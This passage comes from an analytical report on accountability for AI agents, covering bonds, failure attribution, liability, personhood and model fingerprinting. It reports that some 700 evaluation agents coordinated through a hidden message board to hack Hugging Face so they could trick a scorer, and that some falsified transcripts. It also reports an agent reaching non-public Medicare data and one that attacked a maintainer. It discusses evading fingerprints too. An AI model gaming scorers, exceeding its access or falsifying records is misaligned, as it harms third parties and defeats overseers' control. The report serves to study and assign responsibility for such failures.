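| AgentDojo, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 161 | 91.9% | Not modified | 9 of 97 |
| τ³-bench, GLM-4.7-Flash | 123 | 16.3% | 62.6% | 0 of 41; 0 of 41 |
| τ³-bench, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 151 | 19.2% | 57.6% | 1 of 12; 1 of 12 |
| ClawsBench, GLM-5.2 | 8 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 3 of 51; 5 of 51 |
| All | 709 | 63.6% | 79.8% | 6.7%; 7.4% |

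The detection rate was 63.6% overall but differed greatly between benchmarks. AgentDojo supplied 427 of the 709 runs with violations, and its attacks have specific goals, such as sending money to an attacker, that are easy to turn into rules. On the other two benchmarks combined, the original harness caught violations in only 18% of the runs with violations, and the modified harness in 59%. Ordering medicine for a ministry is probably more like customer service than like AgentDojo's attacks.

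The labels are also imperfect. For τ³-bench and ClawsBench, they came from a majority vote of three language models on whether each run contained a violation. Two people checked 30 ClawsBench runs and found five violations, only one of which the models had identified. Some of the false alarms on that benchmark may therefore have been real violations.

### How large a bond must be

These rates are per run, not per violation. If an agent breaks three rules in one run and the system catches one of them, that counts as one detection. The gain and the bond in the following calculation must therefore also be per run.

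Suppose an operator gains G by breaking a promise, and loses a bond of B if the system catches it, which happens with probability d. On average, breaking the promise costs more than it gains only if

B > G / d

For a gain of $1,000 and a detection rate of 63.6%, the bond must exceed $1,000 / 0.636, or about $1,572. This minimum falls to about $1,253 at a detection rate of 79.8% and rises to about $6,150 at 16.3%, the lowest rate in the table.

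These figures are minimums. The system checks a run only if a customer files a claim, so if customers challenged half of the runs with violations, the minimum bond would double from $1,572 to about $3,144. False alarms also weaken the deterrent, because an honest operator sometimes loses its bond too. If the system checked every run and wrongly flagged 6.7% of honest ones, honesty would pay better than cheating only if the bond exceeded 1,000 / (0.636 − 0.067), or about $1,757. An operator that cheats on purpose can also choose violations that the rules are likely to miss.

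The reserve must also be large enough to cover many claims at once. An operator that gained $1,000 by cheating in each of 100 sessions would need to risk about $157,000 in total. With a reserve of only $20,000, it could cheat in all 100 and keep most of the gain.

### How many flagged runs are real violations

A system that is right most of the time can still produce mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose a provider's agents complete 10,000 runs, 2% of which contain a violation, and the system checks them all with the original harness:

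- Of the 200 runs with violations, it flags 63.6%, or about 127.
- Of the 9,800 clean runs, it flags 6.7%, or about 657.
- Of the 784 flagged runs, 127 contain real violations, or about 16%.

The modified harness raises this share only to about 18%, because it catches more violations but also flags slightly more clean runs. The original system's false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1.3% for half of the flagged runs to contain real violations. The problem does not show up in the benchmark results because most of those runs contained violations, and about 96% of the flagged runs were correctly flagged.

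The share should be higher among actual claims, since customers have to risk a deposit and will usually file only when something seems wrong. But if customers used software to challenge every flagged run, most of the money paid out would come from honest providers. Someone should therefore review large claims before the contract pays. Better records would also help. In 15 of the 22 false alarms with the modified harness, the customer had given permission only in ordinary text, which the rule could not parse.

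### Losses and promises that a bond cannot cover

A bond can pay out only the money it holds. In the system Hua and colleagues built, claims wait in a queue once the reserve runs out, and nobody has to refill it. A dishonest provider could trigger violations in its own sessions and claim the reserve before its customers do. The injured party could sue for the rest, but the operator may have no other assets or, if it is a state body, may claim immunity. The operator may also recover little from the model's developer. Hua and colleagues note that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms capped liability at 12 months of fees, with some exceptions.

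Larger bonds would cover more of the harm, but they tie up money that honest operators could use elsewhere. Gatta and colleagues show that this makes honest work less profitable. Larger bonds would probably exclude small suppliers first. Insurance can spread large losses across many operators, but an insurer needs to know how often agents fail and how much the failures cost, and there is little experience of either. For harm that money cannot repair, such as a patient's death, prevention has to come first. Reid and colleagues recommend requiring the principal's explicit approval before an agent makes an irreversible or high-value transaction.

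Many important promises are also too vague for a program to check. Hua and colleagues cite an agent that allegedly published an article attacking a software maintainer who had rejected its work. A log could prove that the agent published the article, but no simple rule can decide whether it was defamatory. Even precise rules can give wrong results. One ClawsBench instruction tells agents to verify before taking a destructive action, but the corresponding rule accepted only one kind of check. It therefore flagged an agent that had looked at the member counts and recent messages of two chat channels before archiving them.

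The parties can replace some vague promises with narrower ones. "Act in the patients' interests" could become "never substitute a drug without a pharmacist's signed approval". For promises that stay vague, Reid and colleagues suggest that contracts define acceptable conduct and name the arbitrators and standards of evidence in advance. Arbitration is slower than automatic payment, but it is better than letting a program decide a question it cannot assess.

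### A bond for the medicine order

The supplier could promise that the product code in every shipment request will match the code in the buyer's signed order. This promise is well suited to automated checking, because both codes are structured data and comparing them requires no judgement. If the supplier's agent requested hydroxyzine for a hydralazine order, the log would prove a violation whether the mistake came from the model or the harness.

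Suppose the supplier saves $1,000 per order by skipping a manual check. Even at the lowest detection rate in the table, a bond of about $6,150 would remove that incentive if the buyer always filed a claim. But replacing the medicine could cost $35,000, so the bond would have to be much larger to compensate the buyer. With a bond that large, if false alarms led to a payout on 6.7% of honest orders, the supplier would lose about $2,300 per honest order on average and would have to raise its prices. The false-alarm rate should be much lower for a simple comparison of codes, but the supplier would reasonably want it measured first.

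The distributor placed the order, so it would hold the claim against the supplier. The ministry would need a similar promise from the distributor, and the two companies could settle separately how to divide the loss. Neither promise would cover a warehouse worker picking the wrong box, because the shipment request would still contain the correct code. To cover that mistake, the supplier would have to make a promise about the goods themselves, which the clinics could check by scanning the boxes on arrival.

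The ministry can also protect itself without anyone's cooperation by having its own software compare the product code in each confirmation with the one in the original order. If the distributor's confirmation named hydroxyzine, the ministry could cancel the order before the medicine left the warehouse, two weeks before the clinics opened the boxes.

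## Assigning responsibility when several agents contribute

If nobody notices the wrong product code in time, the clinics receive the wrong medicine and somebody has to bear the cost. People disagree about how hard it is to decide who. Some think the only difficulty is a lack of evidence, and that an investigator with signed records of every handover and a check on every model could trace the failure to the agent that caused it. Others think a joint failure may not be any one agent's doing, however good the records are. Reid and colleagues, for example, argue that some failures emerge only when agents interact.

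### When two mistakes are each enough

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have prevented the failure. Let Z be 1 if a task fails and 0 if it succeeds. A mistake is decisive if

Z(log of what happened) = 1 and Z(log with the mistake corrected) = 0

If correcting any one of several mistakes would have prevented the failure, the earliest one counts as the decisive error. Suppose a distributor's agent receives an order for hydralazine but asks the supplier for hydroxyzine, which the supplier ships. Correcting that request would have prevented the wrong shipment, so the distributor's agent made the decisive error.

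Now suppose the supplier's agent also made a mistake. It never read the drug's name in the message and copied the product code from an old order for hydroxyzine. Either mistake alone was enough to cause the wrong shipment. If the distributor's agent had written "hydralazine", the supplier's agent would still have copied the old code. If the supplier's agent had read the message, it would have found "hydroxyzine".

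Which step is responsible depends on how the investigator treats the other steps when correcting one, and researchers treat them differently. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, correct one step and let the rest unfold from there. Zhang and colleagues also correct the later steps. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, score each step by how much correcting it improves the outcome once all the earlier steps are correct.

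| Treatment of the other steps | Result of correcting the distributor's step | Result of correcting the supplier's step | Decisive error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later steps unfold as they would have | Hydroxyzine | Hydroxyzine | None |
| Investigator also corrects later steps | Hydralazine | Hydroxyzine | Distributor's |
| Investigator also corrects earlier steps | Hydroxyzine | Hydralazine | Supplier's |

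All three rows describe the same events, so better records would not resolve the difference. An investigator could avoid favouring either company by averaging over both orders of correction. The second correction rescues the shipment in either order, so each company receives half the responsibility. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. It measures contribution and ignores culpability, so the shares would be the same even if one company had mistyped a name and the other had committed fraud.

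Courts have long faced this problem. If two careless people each start a fire, and the fires merge and burn down a house, each can argue that the house would have burned anyway. Courts commonly hold both liable, because either fire alone was enough to destroy the house. By the same reasoning, the ministry could blame both companies.

The definition also gives a doubtful answer when correcting either of two mistakes would have prevented the bad outcome. Suppose only the distributor's agent confused the names, and the warehouse's system then released a drug that its authorisation did not cover. The definition counts the distributor's mistake as decisive because it came first. But the warehouse's check existed to catch such mistakes, and a court might consider its failure just as serious.

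### How well software finds the mistake

Zhang and colleagues built the Who&When benchmark to test whether language models could find decisive errors. It contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the agent and step at fault. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial labels and discussed these until they agreed. The best automated method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time.

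Results on the same benchmark have since improved. EMFA, a method Liao and colleagues published in October 2026, works backwards from the wrong answer to find the steps that contributed to it. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress. A language model then judges, for each of up to four candidate steps, whether correcting that step would have made the task succeed.

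Asking a newer model directly may work about as well. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave the logs to several commercial models without any special method. The table shows the best result in each category. The hand-crafted logs come from one carefully designed team of agents, and the generated logs come from teams that software assembled for each question.

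| Method | Agent, hand-crafted | Step, hand-crafted | Agent, generated | Step, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| EMFA | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Plain prompting | 82.1% (Opus 5) | 39.3% (Opus 4.8) | 66.7% (Opus 5) | 52.4% (GPT-5.6 Terra) |
| DCFA | Not reported | 24.1% (GPT-5) | Not reported | 53.2% (DeepSeek-R1) |

The comparison is rough because the percentages for plain prompting are consistent with test sets of 28 and 63 logs, whereas the full benchmark has 58 hand-crafted and 126 generated logs. DCFA's scoring also uses the correct answer to the original question, which EMFA does not use.

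Accuracy can probably be improved further. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of a small Qwen model as it read the generated logs. The classifier found the right step 47.6% of the time, while the model's own answers were right at most 14.3% of the time. The model's internal activity therefore contained useful information that was missing from its answers. But even the best results in the table fail to identify the right step in nearly half of the generated logs, which average only about nine steps. Wang and colleagues describe their method as a diagnostic aid and warn against using it to judge accountability.

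The benchmark is also much simpler than a dispute between companies. In each log, the agents belong to one team, take turns and have no commercial reason to mislead an investigator, who can read everything they wrote. The distributor and supplier would each hold part of the record and have a reason to blame the other. Most importantly for this disagreement, the experts had to name a single agent as primarily responsible, even though Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that in many logs several agents made mistakes. High accuracy on Who&When therefore can't show that failures are usually one agent's fault, because the experts had to choose one agent for every failure.

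### The Hugging Face attack

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how much harder a real investigation can be. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, and intended its agents to work in isolation. Three researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later studied the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

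Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before it knew who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system. The company had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that its models were behind the attack. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) explains that OpenAI made the connection after an internal investigation. When OpenAI asked for some credentials to be revoked, it learned that they had already stopped working because of the attack.

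IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators eventually reconstructed about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July. A victim's records can therefore show in detail what an intruder did, even when the intruder's operator has to identify it.

OpenAI had an earlier opportunity to investigate. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June about agents using a message board to move through OpenAI's network. The staff on call decided they did not need to stop the evaluation.

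The outside researchers had unusually good but limited access. They spent six days at OpenAI, interviewed nine of its researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Agents had falsified parts of some transcripts. The researchers could not question the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although METR states that the removals did not affect its conclusions except where noted.

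There was also far too much material for three people to read, so the researchers gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR warns that these agents made mistakes and that it might not have noticed if they had lied. The researchers used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free. A health ministry investigating a wrong delivery could not expect similar help from a supplier.

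The attack supports the view that joint failures may have no single responsible agent. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet, and a different agent gained the ability to run code on the company's servers. Correcting any one of the 700 agents would probably not have prevented the attack, because many others were trying the same things. Even stopping the agent that created the main message board might not have been enough, since agents had opened another board about five hours earlier.

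People and organisations contributed too. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible to exploit in the required way. METR thinks this encouraged agents to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI's agents shared a software repository that did not isolate them from one another. Hugging Face's system for processing datasets had two security flaws.

But Hugging Face could make a claim without working out which of the 700 agents did the most damage. OpenAI developed the models, ran the agents and set their task, so it is the obvious defendant.

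### The Medicare portal

An earlier incident took much longer to come to light. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent accessed non-public data through the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, which fits the 84-day delay TechRadar reported. California has since cited the access to Australian government websites in a lawsuit against OpenAI, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

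The delay affects the evidence as well as the victim. An organisation that kept access logs for 60 days would have deleted the relevant entries before it knew it needed them, and its investigators would then depend largely on the records of the company they were investigating. As in the Hugging Face case, however, one company had both developed the model and run the agent, so there was little doubt about whom to hold responsible once OpenAI came forward.

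### Developer, operator, principal and tool provider

In the medicine order, these roles belong to different organisations. If a patient takes the wrong drug and is harmed, they could have an argument against each organisation, and each would have a plausible reply.

| Role | In the medicine order | Argument for liability | Likely reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Company that released the supplier's original model | The model confuses similar drug names, and the developer gave no warning | The supplier altered the model and chose how to use it |
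| Operator | Supplier | It let an untested agent handle medicines | Its agent followed the distributor's message |
| Principal | Ministry | It did not check the confirmation against its order | Its order named the right drug |
| Tool provider | Company behind the warehouse's stock system | The system released a drug outside the authorisation | The request came with valid credentials |

The distributor is also an operator and would probably hold the supplier responsible. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that current protocols can establish that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority. If the distributor's employee had no right to delegate the order, even a perfect chain of credentials would not reveal it.

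Existing law offers some guidance. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. An operator is therefore unlikely to escape liability by blaming its AI agent. In another 2024 case, a US court allowed a claim to proceed against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, on the theory that it had acted as an employer's agent. The court did not decide whether Workday was liable, but the ruling suggests that supplying a tool does not always protect a company from claims by the people the tool affects.

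Criminal law will probably play a smaller part than civil law, which can hold a company responsible for carelessness and sometimes without any fault. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and compares the attack to the Morris worm, a program that spread across the early internet in 1988. But the worm's creator released it deliberately, whereas OpenAI intended its agents to stay in a closed environment. Hugging Face's chief executive has said he believes OpenAI had no malicious intent.

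### Fault or strict liability

Under fault-based liability, an injured party has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Courts may weigh the burden of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. A common way to express this is that a company is careless if it skips a precaution when

B < p × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, p is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. This simple version assumes that the precaution always works. With the figures from the bond example ($1,000 per order for a manual check and $35,000 to replace the medicine), skipping the check is careless only if more than about 2.9% of orders would otherwise go wrong. If the loss could reach $1 million because patients might be injured, the threshold falls to 0.1%. But few operators know their agents' error rates that precisely, and an injured patient is even less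 likely to know them.

Blycha and colleagues argue that the legal test is generally whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it happened. This is their reply to operators who may argue that nobody could have predicted what an agent would do. Many incidents of agents exceeding their instructions are now public, so an operator should expect that kind of harm. The argument is persuasive for common failures, such as an agent ordering the wrong product. It is less clear how far it extends to an unfamiliar failure that appears only when many agents interact.

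California makes a similar argument in the lawsuit it filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state's attorney general calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment (Lecher, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*, 2026). The state accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community at large. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

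Evidence about people may matter more in such a case than evidence about individual agents. A court might ask why staff did not stop the evaluation after the alert on 27 June and what precautions were already available. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concludes that the safeguards on the company's public products would have identified the attack as unsafe. The independent researchers could not assess this, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards. The agreement also excluded how the agents' behaviour arose during training.

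Under strict liability, the injured party does not have to prove carelessness. This would help the patient, who has no access to the supplier's model or its staff's decisions. It would also give the supplier a reason to take precautions that a court might never think to ask about. Blycha and colleagues leave open whether the law should impose strict liability on those who deploy agents, but warn that companies might avoid using agents if they had no practical way to manage or insure the risk. Claimants don't necessarily have to choose between negligence and strict liability in advance. Florida's June 2026 lawsuit over ChatGPT alleges both, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

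Under strict liability, the patient does not have to prove carelessness but still has to show whose agent caused the harm. Some legal systems ease this problem through joint and several liability, which lets an injured party recover the full loss from any one of the responsible parties. That party can then try to recover a share from the others. This protects the patient if the supplier has no money, although a solvent distributor may end up paying for a mistake that was mostly the supplier's.

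For medicines, a reasonable compromise would be to make the distributor that sold the goods to the ministry strictly liable, and let it recover from other companies according to their fault. The distributor, rather than the patient or ministry, would then have to work out from the agents' records who was at fault, which would give it a reason to insist that its suppliers keep those records.

### Attaching legal terms to an agent

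Companies could also settle more of these questions before anything goes wrong. A protocol for legal context would carry legal facts alongside an agent's messages, including who answers for the agent, who authorised it, and which contract and laws apply. Blycha and colleagues propose an architecture called AULA that does much of this. It registers each agent as a legal object, ties it to one or more identified people or companies, and links it to contracts that software can check before the agent acts. A clause in such a contract can bring in the laws and court decisions that applied at the time.

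In the medicine order, the distributor's contract could keep its promise of matching product codes and add a term making the supplier responsible for any mismatch. The software could then stop the shipment, and if it failed to, the companies would already have agreed on who should pay. This would resolve the case of the two sufficient mistakes if the contract stated how to divide the loss.

Blycha and colleagues are promoting their own design, and they list its formal specification, threat model and empirical testing as open questions. The design also works less well for parties that have not joined it. For example, a patient has signed no contract with the distributor or supplier, so an agreement between those companies cannot decide what the patient may claim. Terms such as "reasonable care" are also too vague for a program to check.

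### Should an agent be a legal person?

A more radical proposal is to let an agent own assets, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Companies are already legal persons, so a legal person need not be human or conscious. Supporters can argue that personhood would be useful when no individual or company was clearly at fault. The injured party could claim against the agent's assets without first dividing responsibility among its developer, operator and principal. Personhood might also provide a defendant if an agent kept running after its owner disappeared.

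The main objection is that a company could use the agent to avoid liability. The supplier might give its agent $500, let it accept a $35,000 order and, if something went wrong, tell the ministry to sue the agent. Limited companies create a similar risk, but they have directors whom a court can sometimes punish or disqualify. Since liability does not deter an agent, the arrangement would encourage care only if the supplier could lose something too.

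Copying agents already complicates registration, and it would also make it unclear what counts as the legal person. The law would need a rule for whether 200 copies of an agent are one person with shared debts or 200 people with separate debts. An operator could move the useful parts of an indebted agent into a new one and abandon the original. A registry could record these changes, but a court would still have to decide which copy should inherit the debts.

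The case against personhood is stronger for now. An agent's assets would protect injured parties only if somebody had to fund them, and a compulsory bond or insurance policy could provide the same money without making the agent a person. The injured party could then still pursue the operator for any remaining damages. AULA similarly treats agents as objects for which people and companies remain responsible. The case for personhood would be stronger if agents often operated without an identifiable owner, but even then someone would have to find assets that a court could seize.

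### What would settle the disagreement

Researchers could start by relabelling the 184 failures in Who&When. Experts would name every agent whose mistake contributed, decide whether correcting one mistake would have prevented the failure, and say when they could not choose a single responsible agent. The original labels took about 84 hours, so this would take fairly little time. If nearly all of the failures had one clear cause, better tracing would deserve most of the attention. If many had several causes, a tool that always named one agent would often mislead its users.

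A harder test would simulate orders that pass between several organisations. The researchers would plant mistakes, including pairs in which either mistake alone would cause the failure, and let some operators withhold or falsify records. They would also include failures in which every agent followed its instructions. Independent teams would then try to work out what happened and divide responsibility. Teams that disagreed about the events would need better evidence, but if they agreed about the events and still divided responsibility differently, they would need a legal rule or a contract to decide between them.

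Courts will set some of those rules, but California's lawsuit probably won't resolve this disagreement, because OpenAI ran all the agents in the Hugging Face attack. A more informative case would involve two companies that had each kept good records, made a mistake and blamed the other.

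## Whether open-weight systems can be held to the protocol

In the medicine order, the developer of the distributor's closed model can monitor how the distributor uses it, change it or cut off access. The supplier keeps a copy of an open-weight model on its own machine, so the company that released the original can do none of these things. Some argue that nobody can hold an open-weight model to an agreement, because its developer cannot recall it and anyone who downloads it can remove its safeguards. Others reply that agreements bind people and companies, so the agreement should bind whoever runs the model, who can usually be identified, located and made to pay.

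The main argument for the first view comes from Bateman, Baer and colleagues (2024), a group from AI companies, universities and civil society organisations. In *Beyond Open vs. Closed*, they warn that the harms of releasing weights can be irrevocable and extremely difficult to monitor or restrict. Chan and colleagues give a reason for the second view. They would link a legal person to one running instance of an agent, because two instances of the same model can have different users, behave differently and deserve different treatment.

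### Who can promise what

When a developer releases a model, it can publish a hash of the file and sign the results of its own tests. Anyone can later use the hash to confirm that they have the same file. The developer can also attach licence terms, but it can't see who follows them.

Somebody else then downloads the file and alters it, perhaps by training it further, quantising it or merging it with other models by blending their weights. At first only they know what they changed, so only they can name the parent model, describe the changes and publish a hash of the result, and many people don't. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosted about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, and that its field for naming a parent model is optional and unverified. An earlier study cited in the paper found that more than 60% of the models there had no documented parent.

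An altered copy of an open-weight model may move to a new host. A repository can promise that the file it offers is the one it received. A company that runs the model for customers can promise that it loaded a file with a particular hash. A cloud company that only rents out machines may not know which model its customers run.

Finally, an operator connects the copy to a harness and tools, and it starts to take orders. Only the operator can accept responsibility for the result or promise that this copy, with these instructions, handled the ministry's order. The ministry therefore needs the operator's promise most, and the original developer's promise is a poor substitute.

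### Why a certificate does not carry over

Suppose an auditor certifies the original model and includes its hash in the certificate. If the supplier changes a single weight, the hash no longer matches, so the certificate does not cover the supplier's copy.

The auditor could try to avoid this by extending the certificate to any model derived from the original. But the certificate records how the original behaved in tests, and people usually train a model further to change how it behaves. Further training can also have unintended effects. A supplier that trained its model on old orders might make it faster at finding products but also more likely to repeat an old product code.

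An auditor might reasonably accept a quantised copy of a certified model after repeating the most important tests, but a model that has had substantial further training needs a new certificate. A merged model also needs one, because it could have inherited a weakness from any of the models combined to make it.

Knowing a model's ancestry is still useful. It can expose an operator that passes off an altered copy of another model as its own. If researchers discover that a popular model confuses similar drug names, buyers will also want to know which of their suppliers use a descendant of it.

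### Tracing ancestry from the weights

Fingerprinting identifies a model by features that survive alteration and that unrelated models lack. The most reliable methods compare the weights of two models directly. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, use the fact that most language models consist of blocks, each of which adds a correction to the numbers passing through it. For each block, they multiply together the matrices that produce the correction, which gives a square matrix M with d rows. Training pushes M towards a multiple of the identity matrix, I, even in unrelated models, so they subtract that shared part:

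R = M − (tr(M) / d) × I

Here, tr(M) is the sum of the entries on M's diagonal. The method then matches the blocks of the two models, calculates the cosine similarity between each pair of R matrices and averages the results. Related models should score close to 1 and unrelated models close to 0.

Thakur and Khoury compared Meta's LLaMA-2-7B with ten public models. Two lightly altered descendants scored 0.995 and 0.996, while CodeLlama, which had much more additional training, scored 0.336. Seven independently trained models with the same architecture scored at most 0.0004. The method also perfectly separated related from unrelated models on two sets of much smaller networks.

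The formal guarantee is weaker than these scores suggest. The method declares two models related if their score exceeds the highest score from n unrelated models. Even if those n models are a fair sample, the chance that another unrelated model would beat them all can be as high as

1 / (n + 1)

With seven unrelated models, this is 12.5%. The gap between 0.336 and 0.0004 is more convincing than the guarantee, but a court might want many more comparisons before relying on the result.

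The test needs both sets of weights, and the two models must have the same depth and width. It is symmetric, so it cannot show which model came first. It also cannot detect distillation, in which someone trains a new model to imitate another's answers, because the two models share no weights. A distilled model could copy the original's confusion between two drugs and still score close to zero.

Bin Adil and Aamir have turned several older methods into a free tool that reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a model's weights, which may occupy 15 gigabytes, and takes about two minutes. In their benchmark, it identified the right parent for all 13 altered models and made no false matches in 107 comparisons. But the benchmark is small. Even if the comparisons were independent, a tool that made false matches 2.8% of the time would have a 5% chance of making none in 107 comparisons (0.972¹⁰⁷ ≈ 0.05).

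The tool can also estimate how much each parent model contributed to a merged model. If a merge blends its parents' weights in fixed proportions, the same proportions apply to any sample of those weights. The tool therefore searches for the proportions that add up to one and best reproduce the merged model's sample. For a model whose creator had published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, it estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. But someone has to supply a list of possible parents, and the estimate can be misleading if a true parent is missing from the list.

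A 2025 dispute shows why independent testers matter. An anonymous group claimed that a Huawei model was derived from one of Alibaba's, citing a correlation of 0.927 between certain patterns in the two models' weights. Unrelated models typically had correlations of 0.3 to 0.7. Huawei denied the claim, the group's analysis went offline, and according to Bin Adil and Aamir, no neutral party could repeat the calculation.

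These methods may not work for every agent. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that weight-based tests designed for language models were much worse at identifying models that also process images or other media.

### Tracing ancestry from the answers

A buyer usually can't see a supplier's weights and has to rely on the agent's answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test of whether a suspect model agrees with a possible parent more often than unrelated models do. On more than 600 models, the test found 80% to 90% of the derived models, and 90% to 95% of the matches it reported were correct.

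Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, looked instead for inherited mistakes. They gave the parent model 3,000 multiple-choice questions and selected 40 that it consistently and confidently got wrong, in ways that an unrelated model rarely did. They then put each question to the suspected descendant four times, reordering the options each time. The score is the share of the 160 answers that match the parent's mistakes. In an illustration with one Qwen model, a descendant gave the parent's answer to 39 of the 40 questions, and an unrelated model gave it to 10.

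The test detected 86 of 98 related pairs (87.8%) when set to flag 1% of unrelated pairs. It detected 93.5% in a second experiment, which varied the models' instructions and settings. The method from Nikolić and colleagues detected only 19.4% of related pairs in the first experiment.

The difference seems to come largely from the prompt format. Many of the suspect models received their questions in a chat format, while the testers had built some of the parent models' fingerprints from plain text. When every model received plain text, the best of the older tests detected 81.6% of related pairs and the new one detected 89.8%. A ministry can't control the format because it reaches the model only through the supplier's harness, which might also block the test questions.

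Even at a 1% false-positive rate, a tester who has no particular model in mind and compares an agent with 100 unrelated ones should expect about one false match. Zhang and colleagues advise against using their test as the sole basis for enforcement, and they assume that the operator doesn't try to evade it.

Developers can prepare for such disputes. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the order of a model's training data. Recent examples tend to leave stronger traces in a model than early ones, so a developer that knows the order can look for signs of it in a suspect model or in text that the model generated. A developer can also insert a fingerprint before release by training the model to give an unusual answer to a secret question. In tests described in *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), most models kept their fingerprints after further training, and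 the fingerprints also survived quantisation.

These results cover ordinary alterations by people with nothing to hide. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) tested ten published schemes against a host trying to evade them, and most failed completely. Methods that compare weights are probably harder to evade, but Thakur and Khoury found that someone could lower a small network's score to the threshold for unrelated models while losing only 1.5% of its performance. Failing to find a match is therefore weak evidence that two models are unrelated if the operator has a reason to hide the link, though a match is still useful evidence that they are related.

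### Pressure from other companies

Even if tests cannot expose an unwilling operator, other companies can require proof before doing business with it. Four kinds of organisation can do this.

| Organisation | Possible requirement | Operators it reaches | Operators it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterparties | A responsible person and a registered hash | Anyone who wants their business, wherever the model runs | Those who find less careful customers or need nobody's consent |
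| Cloud hosts | Verified customers and records of the models they load | Those who rent machines or use a hosted model | Those who use their own hardware or a host in a country without the duty |
| Payment services | A responsible person behind each agent that buys or sells | Those who use banks and cards | Those who use cryptocurrency or do not need payment |
| Model repositories | A named parent and a check of ancestry | Those who publish altered copies | Those who alter a model privately |

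Counterparties have the widest reach, because their refusal to deal with an operator affects even one that runs everything on its own hardware. Chan and colleagues suggest that a certification system could warn agents away from counterparties that lack certain safeguards, much as web browsers warn people about sites without a secure connection.

Getting enough companies to take part is difficult. If one distributor demands proof and its competitors don't, the supplier can sell to the competitors. Reid and colleagues describe the coverage of voluntary standards as "incomplete by construction", since nobody can make every operator join. A few large buyers could still have a strong effect where suppliers depend on them. For example, a health ministry that bought most of a country's blood pressure medicine could set terms that a small online shop could not.

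Cloud hosts could verify their customers' identities, keep records and suspend a customer after a court order. A host that runs a model for a customer could also record the hash of each file it loads. This would be harder for a host that only rents out machines, because it would have to inspect its customers' private work, and many customers have good reasons to object. It would be simpler to require the host to keep the customer's name and disclose it only after a legal request.

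Payment companies already have some of the necessary systems. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard's Agent Pay launched in Australia in January 2026. It lets the merchant, the merchant's bank and the card issuer recognise that an agent made a purchase. Visa and Stripe launched similar services around the same time. Recognising an agent doesn't reveal which model it runs on, but a payment company could require that a person be responsible for the agent before processing its transactions. The requirement would apply even to an operator with its own hardware, if it wanted to be paid in the ordinary way.

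Hosting sites could check a model's ancestry when somebody uploads it. At two minutes each, checking 2.9 million repositories would take one computer about 11 years, but 1,000 computers could finish in about four days. Mistakes would be a bigger obstacle than computing time. If the check wrongly contradicted the stated parent of one model in 1,000, it would affect up to 2,900 repositories. Sites should therefore ask the publisher to explain a mismatch before they remove anything. The check would also not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

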